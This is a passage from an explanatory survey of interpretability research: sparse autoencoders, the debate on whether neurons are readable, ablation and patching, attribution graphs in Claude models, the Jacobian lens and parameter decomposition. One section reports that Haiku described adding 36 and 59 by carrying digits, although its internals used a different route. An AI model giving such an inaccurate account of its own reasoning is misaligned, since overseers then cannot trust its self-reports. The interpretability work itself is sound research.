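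The experiment proves that superposition can happen, but it is weaker evidence about real networks, as Elhage and colleagues warn. They made their features independent of one another, so the networks had no related features to group together. Real networks represent things such as cats, dogs and cars, which have plenty in common.

### Learning a dictionary of features

If features are directions across many neurons, someone has to find those directions. Since 2023 the usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a small number of active features. If a is the list of activations at one place in the model, then

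f = ReLU(Ea + c)

â = Df + d

Here f is a list of feature strengths, usually much longer than a, and â is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to make this loss small:

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises having many features on at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of D have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the second penalty by shrinking the feature strengths and lengthening the columns.

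For each learned feature, a row of E and a threshold in c determine when the feature is on, and a column of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training doesn't name the features, so researchers look at the texts or images that turn each one on most strongly and try to say what they have in common. An autoencoder with five features, trained on the two numbers of the pentagon network, could in principle find all five directions without seeing the original features.

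A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model but not how the model computes the next activations from them. A transcoder imitates that computation for an MLP layer by learning to produce the layer's output from its input, again using only a few active features at a time. Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and follow connections from feature to feature, as they do when they draw attribution graphs.

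These dictionaries are large. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. The transcoders had 49,152 features per layer (16 per neuron), or 589,824 in all. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and later ones.

### What the replacement loses

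To find out how much a dictionary misses, researchers replace the real activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts text. Suppose the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2, while setting the activations to zero would have raised it to 10. By one common measure, the dictionary has recovered 7.8 of the 8 points that zeroing would add, or 97.5%.

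A small increase in loss may correspond to a large difference in training compute. If it takes ten times as much compute to lower the loss from 2.2 to 2.0, then a model whose loss rises to 2.2 with the dictionary in it is only as good as one trained with a tenth of the compute. In 2024, OpenAI applied this measure to a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on one layer of GPT-4. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. This doesn't mean that the dictionary contained only 10% of the features, because the worse predictions could come from missing a few important features, missing many rare ones, or small errors everywhere.

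Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This estimate was for an autoencoder at a single layer, and studying a whole circuit requires several. Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's study, agreed and called the percentages measured against a baseline of zeroed activations "really quite wonky". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find, and guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful anyway.

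### Different dictionaries for the same model

Incomplete dictionaries are harder to accept because different training runs can find different features. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Each dictionary had about 131,000 features, of which only around 30% were shared.

The features also depend on the dictionary's size. Leask and colleagues, also in 2025, inserted features from large dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some of these features carried information the smaller dictionaries lacked. But the features in large dictionaries aren't basic units. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on the directions of the learned features, a feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

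The penalty in the loss is one reason to expect such compounds. Suppose two features at right angles always occur together, each with strength 1. Listing them separately adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature halfway between them, with strength √2, gives exactly the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training will therefore favour the compound even if the model later uses the two parts separately.

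A dictionary of features can be useful even if another dictionary would contain different ones. But researchers can't assume that a learned feature is a unit the model itself uses in its computation just because it has a clear meaning.

### Were the neurons legible all along?

Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, is that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped discover some of the evidence that made superposition convincing.

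One piece of that evidence was a circuit in InceptionV1, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure this interpretation requires. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata also now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape that both have in common.

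Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. This last result is the best of Cammarata's arguments against superposition, because under superposition a network with too few neurons should use the same neuron for unrelated things. The neurons in smaller networks responded to broader categories instead. For example, a smaller network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger network had neurons for many specific kinds.

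Cammarata attributes much of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect new things that build on what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

This history makes the grouping much less arbitrary than superposition would. But someone reading a single activation still can't tell whether the neuron has detected two letters or a phrase about home repairs. A series of sensible steps can also produce a result very different from its starting point.

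### Counting legible neurons

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about nine in ten neuron poles do a single main job, though many also have minor offshoots on related themes. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Results were similar in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

A pole is one side, positive or negative, of a neuron's range. Neurons in recent language models multiply two weighted sums after applying the Swish function to one of them. If the sums are 2 and −3, and Swish is applied to the 2, the activation is about 1.76 × (−3), or −5.28. Such a neuron can be strongly negative for one kind of text and strongly positive for another. Counting each pole separately makes the score more generous, because a neuron with a different role on each side counts as two units with one role each.

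The results from 2023 were far worse. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, tools and scoring methods have all changed since then, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% comes from the networks themselves.

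The auditor also has to decide how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It has one job at a high threshold and several related jobs at a lower one. The auditor can set the threshold as a percentile of all activations or as a fraction of the neuron's strongest one. The auditor can also treat similar idioms in two languages as one thing or two. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations only. Not being an arbitrary mixture is a looser standard than having one main job.

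Sometimes the tool makes a neuron look like a mixture when it isn't. When the Titanic neuron seemed to be doing something unrelated, it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier text. Such corrections are legitimate, but if auditors recheck only the neurons that seem messy, the count of clean neurons can only go up. Cammarata doesn't put much weight on a single score, and included one partly because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

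### Testing the labels

A more objective test is whether a label lets someone predict what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and wrote descriptions of those neurons.

Given a description of the neuron, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. That is good, but random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 100, and the model misses 5% of those passages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495.

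In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues ablated the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted token by token from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. New text written from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues then sorted each neuron's firings into "modes", according to which earlier parts of the model drove the neuron and which later parts used its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

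Most of these results concern strong activations, which leaves open whether the weak ones do anything. When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations, the loss rose by 2.9%, which may be a larger effect than it sounds. If the loss started at 2.0 and a tenfold increase in compute lowered it by 0.2, as in the earlier example, this rise would be equivalent to losing about half the pretraining compute.

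*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is an outside test of this sparsity. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (models without experts), larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
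|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept in their model. The 7.8% excludes an expert that is always on. Counting that expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons, though inneratom-ai found that 12% would be enough if all the neurons were ranked together.

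Expert neurons may look more selective partly because the model sorts the tokens first. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own routing, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It is unknown whether this also happens in the model Tigges and colleagues used. The group plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

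### What a neuron adds

A neuron's label usually describes the text that makes the neuron fire. An MLP neuron also changes the residual stream by adding its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these effects in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the writer of the Gospel of John. The neuron seems polysemantic if we look at what makes it fire, but its output has a single effect, making the token "John" more likely. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly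 the same meaning if they move it to most other layers.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen this way detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and neither use requires a separate dictionary.

Neurons may be good units for MLP layers, but the residual stream has no neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons of a well-trained model working near its capacity. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, with errors that probably wouldn't be worthwhile to correct. Linsefors also cites a method that splits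 a model's weights into simple components and finds fewer active ones in MLP layers than there are neurons. On this view, Elhage and colleagues' toy networks are a better guide to the stream than to the neurons.

Some units may need more than one dimension. The addition network in the clock example represents each number as a position on a circle, which no single direction can capture. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a vision model that similarly represents a rabbit in a small space, with its ears in one place and its face in another. Balsam expects researchers to use different tools for the residual stream, the MLP layers and attention.

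### Labels and mechanisms

According to *Media Monitor*, the Stanford researcher Chris Potts considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, and Nanda found the work interesting but not a major change to the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some enthusiasts had gone too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

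Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that people can label most neurons with the claim that they know what those neurons contribute to the computation. Cammarata's 90% is about labels, so it doesn't conflict with *Media Monitor*'s report that ARC's Jacob Hilton thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work.

In the Pizza network for addition, someone could label each ReLU neuron with the directions that turn it on and still not know how the layer doubles an angle. To explain that, researchers also had to discover that the neurons together carry out numerical integration.

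Tigges and colleagues' modes are somewhat more informative than labels because they reflect what drives a neuron and what uses its output. But the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token. Someone reading their labels at one per second would take more than three days, and still wouldn't learn from them how the neurons work together.

The labels also have to be accurate on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose of this research was to explain and anticipate unexpected harmful behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A description of a neuron or learned feature that predicts its activation well on ordinary text could fail in those situations.

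## Through which internal features does a decision pass?

A feature's label describes what turns it on across many texts, but not whether it mattered for a particular answer. To find that out, researchers examine the model's internal values from the run that produced the answer, or repeat the run with some of those values changed.

### Reading, removing and copying activations

The simplest measurement is a part's direct contribution to an output score, which is its activation times the weight connecting it to that score. When the ten-weight network receives 3 and then 1, the final values are A = 0 and B = 2. The margin between the two scores is 2(B − A), or 4, all of which comes from B.

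In a standard transformer, the final residual stream is the sum of everything the layers have added to it, so the same calculation works there. To see how much one attention head raised the score for "Mary", we multiply the head's output by the output weights for "Mary". (A rescaling step just before the output makes the result approximate.)

A part's direct contribution to the scores leaves out its effects through later parts. For example, A's value after the first reading has no direct connection to the scores, but setting it to zero makes the network pick the wrong number. Ablation catches such effects, but the result depends on the replacement value. A part's value may rarely be zero, and later parts may rely on its usual level, so mean ablation uses the part's average over many inputs. Activation patching copies the value from a run on a different input. The table shows how these changes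 affect the run with 3 and 1, where the copied values come from a run with 1 and 3.

| Change to the run with 3 and 1 | Final A, B | Margin for "the second is smaller" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2 | 4 |
| Set final A to zero | 0, 2 | 4 |
| Set final B to zero | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Set final A to its average | 0.56, 2 | 2.9 |
| Set final B to its average | 0, 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Copy final A from the other run | 2, 2 | 0 |
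| Copy final B from the other run | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Copy A after the first reading | 0, 0 | 0 |

(The averages assume that both inputs come from a standard normal distribution.)

Zeroing the final B removes the whole margin, and zeroing the final A changes nothing because it was already 0. Both results agree with the direct contributions. But A's final value does matter when compared with its average or its value in the other run. The network favoured the second number so strongly partly because A was 0 rather than higher.

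As with input variables, a gradient can approximate the effect of patching every part at once:

change in margin ≈ (copied value − original value) × gradient of the margin

For A after the first reading, the gradient is 2 and copying lowers the value from 3 to 1, so the predicted change is −4. This prediction is exact because this network's margin is linear in A − B. In large models, the approximation can be very inaccurate. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that gradients tend to underestimate the effects of ablation when an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. Suppose a head gives one token a score of 10 and another a score of 0, so that softmax puts 99.995% of its attention on the first. An ablation that lowered the 10 to 0 would reduce that share to 50%, but the gradient predicts a drop of less than 0.05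 percentage points.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used ablation and patching to trace how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average margin was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

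Zeroing heads gave noisy results, so Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name appears in a certain place, but not which name it is or whether it has appeared before.

Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output using path patching, which copies a head's output from another run, but only along the direct routes to a chosen target, so that changes to other heads don't affect the result. With the output scores as the target, patching any of three heads in the later layers sharply reduced the margin. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the right name, and they seem to copy whatever name they attend to. When the researchers simulated one of these heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five output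 tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Patching then identified four more heads that made these three attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Repeating this process produced a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups, which together find the names, rule out the repeated one, and output the other.

| Group | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
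| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | Signal the same repeat, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the end of the prompt, pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong |
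| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name to the output if researchers ablate the name movers |

The backup heads are a problem for ablation in general. If other parts take over when a part is removed, the damage will be small even if that part contributed most to the output in the original run. Measuring direct contributions avoids this problem because it doesn't change the run.

The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Ablating any one of them after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together left the model unable to do the task, so they contribute something the explanation doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

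Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small gets some of the prompts wrong. The model failed on about a fifth of them there, compared with 0.7% in Wang and colleagues' study. The difference may reflect stricter scoring in the newer paper, since Wang and colleagues checked only whether the model ranked the right name above the wrong one.

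### Building an attribution graph

An attention head is a large unit that may do unrelated things in other sentences. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that uses learned features instead (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt contributed to one output token. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

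The first step is to replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the layers' outputs using features. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. The imitation isn't good enough to use on its own, because errors in early layers affect the later ones. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

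So they correct the replacement model for one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt and freeze its attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations. They also record the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the replacement's, and add it back in. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect later features but are unexplained. With these corrections, the replacement's output on that prompt matches the original model's exactly.

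Once attention is frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's activation threshold. The input to a feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Each contribution is the source's activation times the weight between source and target, and the graph shows it as an arrow. In the ten-weight network with 3 and 1, neuron B receives 3 from the old A and −1 from q, so a graph would have arrows of 3 and −1 leading to B. Neuron A receives −3 and 1, which add up to −2, so it stays off and does not appear in the graph.

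A short prompt can still produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. With the default settings, it removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and what remains explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand. For example, one prompt turned on three features for the word "digital" in different contexts, but for that prompt it only mattered that the word starts with D.

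The graph describes the replacement model, which may not work the way the original does. To check the graph, the researchers change features in the original model, often by reversing their sign, and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. When they ablated features, the predicted and actual effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72. The checks in the case studies are looser. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, looked mainly at the direction of the effect, and picked the range of layers where it was strongest. They also kept attention frozen.

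### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to a range of tasks. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have identified the state first, or it might have just learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas turn on features for Texas, and the word "capital" turns on features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". Other arrows go straight from Dallas to Austin.

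Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to answers that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This was the most convincing test because almost any damage could have stopped the model from answering "Austin", but damage would be very unlikely to produce the capital of California.

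### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

The model needs the intermediate step because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly. Each feature adds separate contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If its input is above the threshold for both sums that make 5, it must also be above the threshold for at least one of the two that don't. So the model first has to recognise particular pairs, as in a table of sums.

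Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing those for "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

The same pair feature is active in some academic references. One is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which dates from 1995 because each volume's year is 1959 plus its number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does addition and doesn't just respond to the plus sign or the question's format.

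When asked how it had got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People learn that method at school, but the graph shows a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to calculate them through a separate process.

Other researchers have found signs that language models add using something like the Clock, with separate calculations for size and for remainders. Ameisen and colleagues think their features may be high- and low-precision versions of that method, and say the features aren't guaranteed to be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

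### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from the successes. Even in those examples, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does.

The frozen attention is the most serious gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that option, which is the main thing to explain. A graph of the indirect-object circuit would presumably have the same gap, since most of that circuit concerns why the name movers attend to "Mary". The graph might show little more than "Mary" in the prompt leading to "Mary" in the output.

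A July 2025 method listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it still doesn't find units of attention that are spread over several heads.

Error nodes can also hide the part of a computation that researchers want to explain. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and the rest to error nodes. When a prompt used scrambled spelling to request malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

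The graphs also omit inactive features, like neuron A in the ten-weight example. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are on by default until a familiar name switches them off. When the model invents an answer, it may be because these features were off when they should have been on. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

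Finally, each graph covers one prompt, and the graphs are hard to combine. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted the word did so only in some contexts, and larger transcoders had more specialised features.

Other researchers can now look for such problems themselves. Anthropic released tools in May 2025 for making graphs of open-weight models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a set of replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

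### Influence and computation

Bushnaq and colleagues' more basic objection is that an attribution graph records how strongly each part influenced later parts, but nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. They think a full explanation should be an algorithm that someone could run in place of the network.

The arrows into neuron B, 3 and −1, show why. They give the size of each contribution but not the function that B applies to their sum. B is a ReLU neuron, so if q rose from 1 to 5, B would be 0, but someone who had only the arrows might predict 3 − 5 = −2.

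The objection applies to the graphs in their own paper, which connect pieces of a model's weights instead of learned features. They still consider such graphs a useful basic picture of how information flows.

It applies a little less to Anthropic's method. The replacement model behind each graph specifies a function for every feature, so it is an algorithm that a computer can run with some values changed. But its attention patterns and errors stay fixed at their values for the original prompt, and its results soon drift from those of the real model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The replacement model is therefore reliable only for small changes and over short distances through the network.

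### Unspoken words

Researchers can also look for directions that mean the same thing on every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the residual stream that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later.

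To do so, they calculated how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the stream at the last layer, and averaged the result over many positions in a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer. If h is the stream at that layer, the calculation

softmax(W norm(Jh))

gives a ranked list of words, where W contains the model's output weights and norm is the usual rescaling. They call this the Jacobian lens. Without J, it becomes an older tool, the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last. Like a direct contribution, the logit lens ignores what later layers do. J adds their average effect.

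For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, although the word isn't in the prompt or the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues measured how far the stream pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

A similar swap changed a rhyme. Sonnet 4.5 was going to end a line of verse with "the coming fight", and "fight" appeared in the lens before the line began. After the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light". Lindsey and colleagues had already used attribution graphs to find planned rhymes in Haiku, so the evidence that models plan rhymes comes from two quite different methods.

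On 50 prompts that needed an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the worry that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8".

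Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean everything that a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can represent together. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations but has a disproportionate effect on reasoning. They built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the J-space.

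Some tasks don't depend on the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, Sonnet 4.5 names Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When researchers replace "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it names Victor Hugo. But if the task is to continue the passage, the model keeps writing fluent Spanish despite the replacement. The word "Spanish" appears in the lens in both tasks, so its presence there doesn't show that the model is using it for the task. Testing that requires changing the word and checking whether the output changes.

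Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes the idea of a workspace from a theory of human consciousness and compares the J-space with the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control. In a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache note several close similarities to the human version. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) points out that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels anything. Anthropic's paper takes no position on whether it does, and the swaps are equally informative either way.

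The lens has limits as an explanation of a decision. It covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. When Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same direction would work in many questions, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The lens also shows the concepts at each layer but not the operations between them. For example, it shows that Sonnet 4.5 got from "spider" to 8, but not how the later layers look up the number of legs.

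## Which weights does a decision depend on?

A network uses its weights to compute one internal value from another, such as 8 from "spider". To explain these steps, researchers need to know which weights an answer depends on and what those weights do. Studying weights one at a time rarely works, because a single weight is usually too small a part of the network to have its own function.

### Single weights and larger pieces

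In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule can describe when a weight matters. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write rules describing those places. A rule passed if keeping the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and keeping it only where the rule didn't apply undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of the text. In two ordinary transformers, only 1.5% and 0.4% of the sampled weights had a rule that reliably passed on new text.

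The ten-weight network shows why larger pieces may work better. Four of its weights carry the old values of A and B forward:

| | From old A | From old B |
|---|---|---|
| Into new A | −1 | 1 |
| Into new B | 1 | −1 |

The −1 in the top left corner means little by itself. But both rows are multiples of (1, −1), so the four weights together do one thing. They read the difference A − B, subtract it from the sum going into A, and add it to the sum going into B. A grid like this is a rank-one matrix, which means that it equals a column of numbers times a row of numbers:

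W = uvᵀ, with u = (−1, 1) and v = (1, −1)

Here v is the direction the piece reads and u is the direction it writes. The other six weights form two more rank-one matrices. One adds each new number to A's sum and subtracts it from B's, and the other turns A − B into the two scores. The network therefore consists of three pieces, each with a clear function.

This description keeps the network's functional form. The pieces add up to the original weights, any combination of them is a set of weights the same network could have had, and the ReLU neurons are unchanged. A transcoder instead replaces a layer with a wider one, which may be able to compute things the original layer couldn't. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this replacement makes it hard to relate a transcoder's description to the original weights, or to know which of them to edit.

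### Removing parts in any combination

The table shows what happens in the ten-weight network when we ablate some of its weights, with p = 3 and q = 1.

| Weights removed | Final A, B | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 2 | −2, 2 |
| From A to itself | 1, 2 | −1, 1 |
| The two output weights that read A | 0, 2 | −2, 2 |
| All three of these | 1, 2 | −2, 2 |

Removing only the weight from A to itself halves the margin between the scores. That weight keeps neuron A off, which matters as long as the output weights from A are in place. Someone who removed all three weights together would wrongly conclude that the decision doesn't depend on any of them.

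A better test counts a set of weights as unneeded only if removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. By this test, four weights are unneeded: the two output weights applied to A and the two weights applied to the old value of B, which is 0. The other six are needed, including the one from A to itself.

The stricter test matters most when someone combines explanations of different decisions. For 3 and 1, five weights are enough to reproduce the scores: the two input weights, the weight from A to B, and the two output weights that read B. For −5 and −2, five are also enough: the two input weights, the weight from B to A, and the two output weights that read A. The two lists combine to eight weights, but a network with only those eight gets the scores wrong in both cases, and for 3 and 2 it picks the wrong number. Both lists leave out the weights from each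 neuron to itself. The stricter test would have put one of them on each list, and the combined list would then be the whole network.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone invents a separate set of weights for every training example and switches on only the set for the current one. This would reproduce every output, but it would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. The stricter test rules it out by also requiring that switching on the sets for all the other examples not disrupt the output.

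### Finding the pieces automatically

Parameter decomposition methods search for such pieces. The earliest, attribution-based parameter decomposition, came out in early 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why it was impractical. Each piece took up as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to guess in advance how many pieces an input would use, and the method relied on gradients, which often estimate importance poorly. The paper's replacement method uses rank-one pieces and removes random amounts of those it predicts are unneeded. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks.

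*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted the random method to transformers and applied it to GPT-2 small, using just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. This produced 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP layer made the right sport much less likely for one athlete, with little effect on the other. The model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", so the edit affected the step from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

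In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model, though a small one. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

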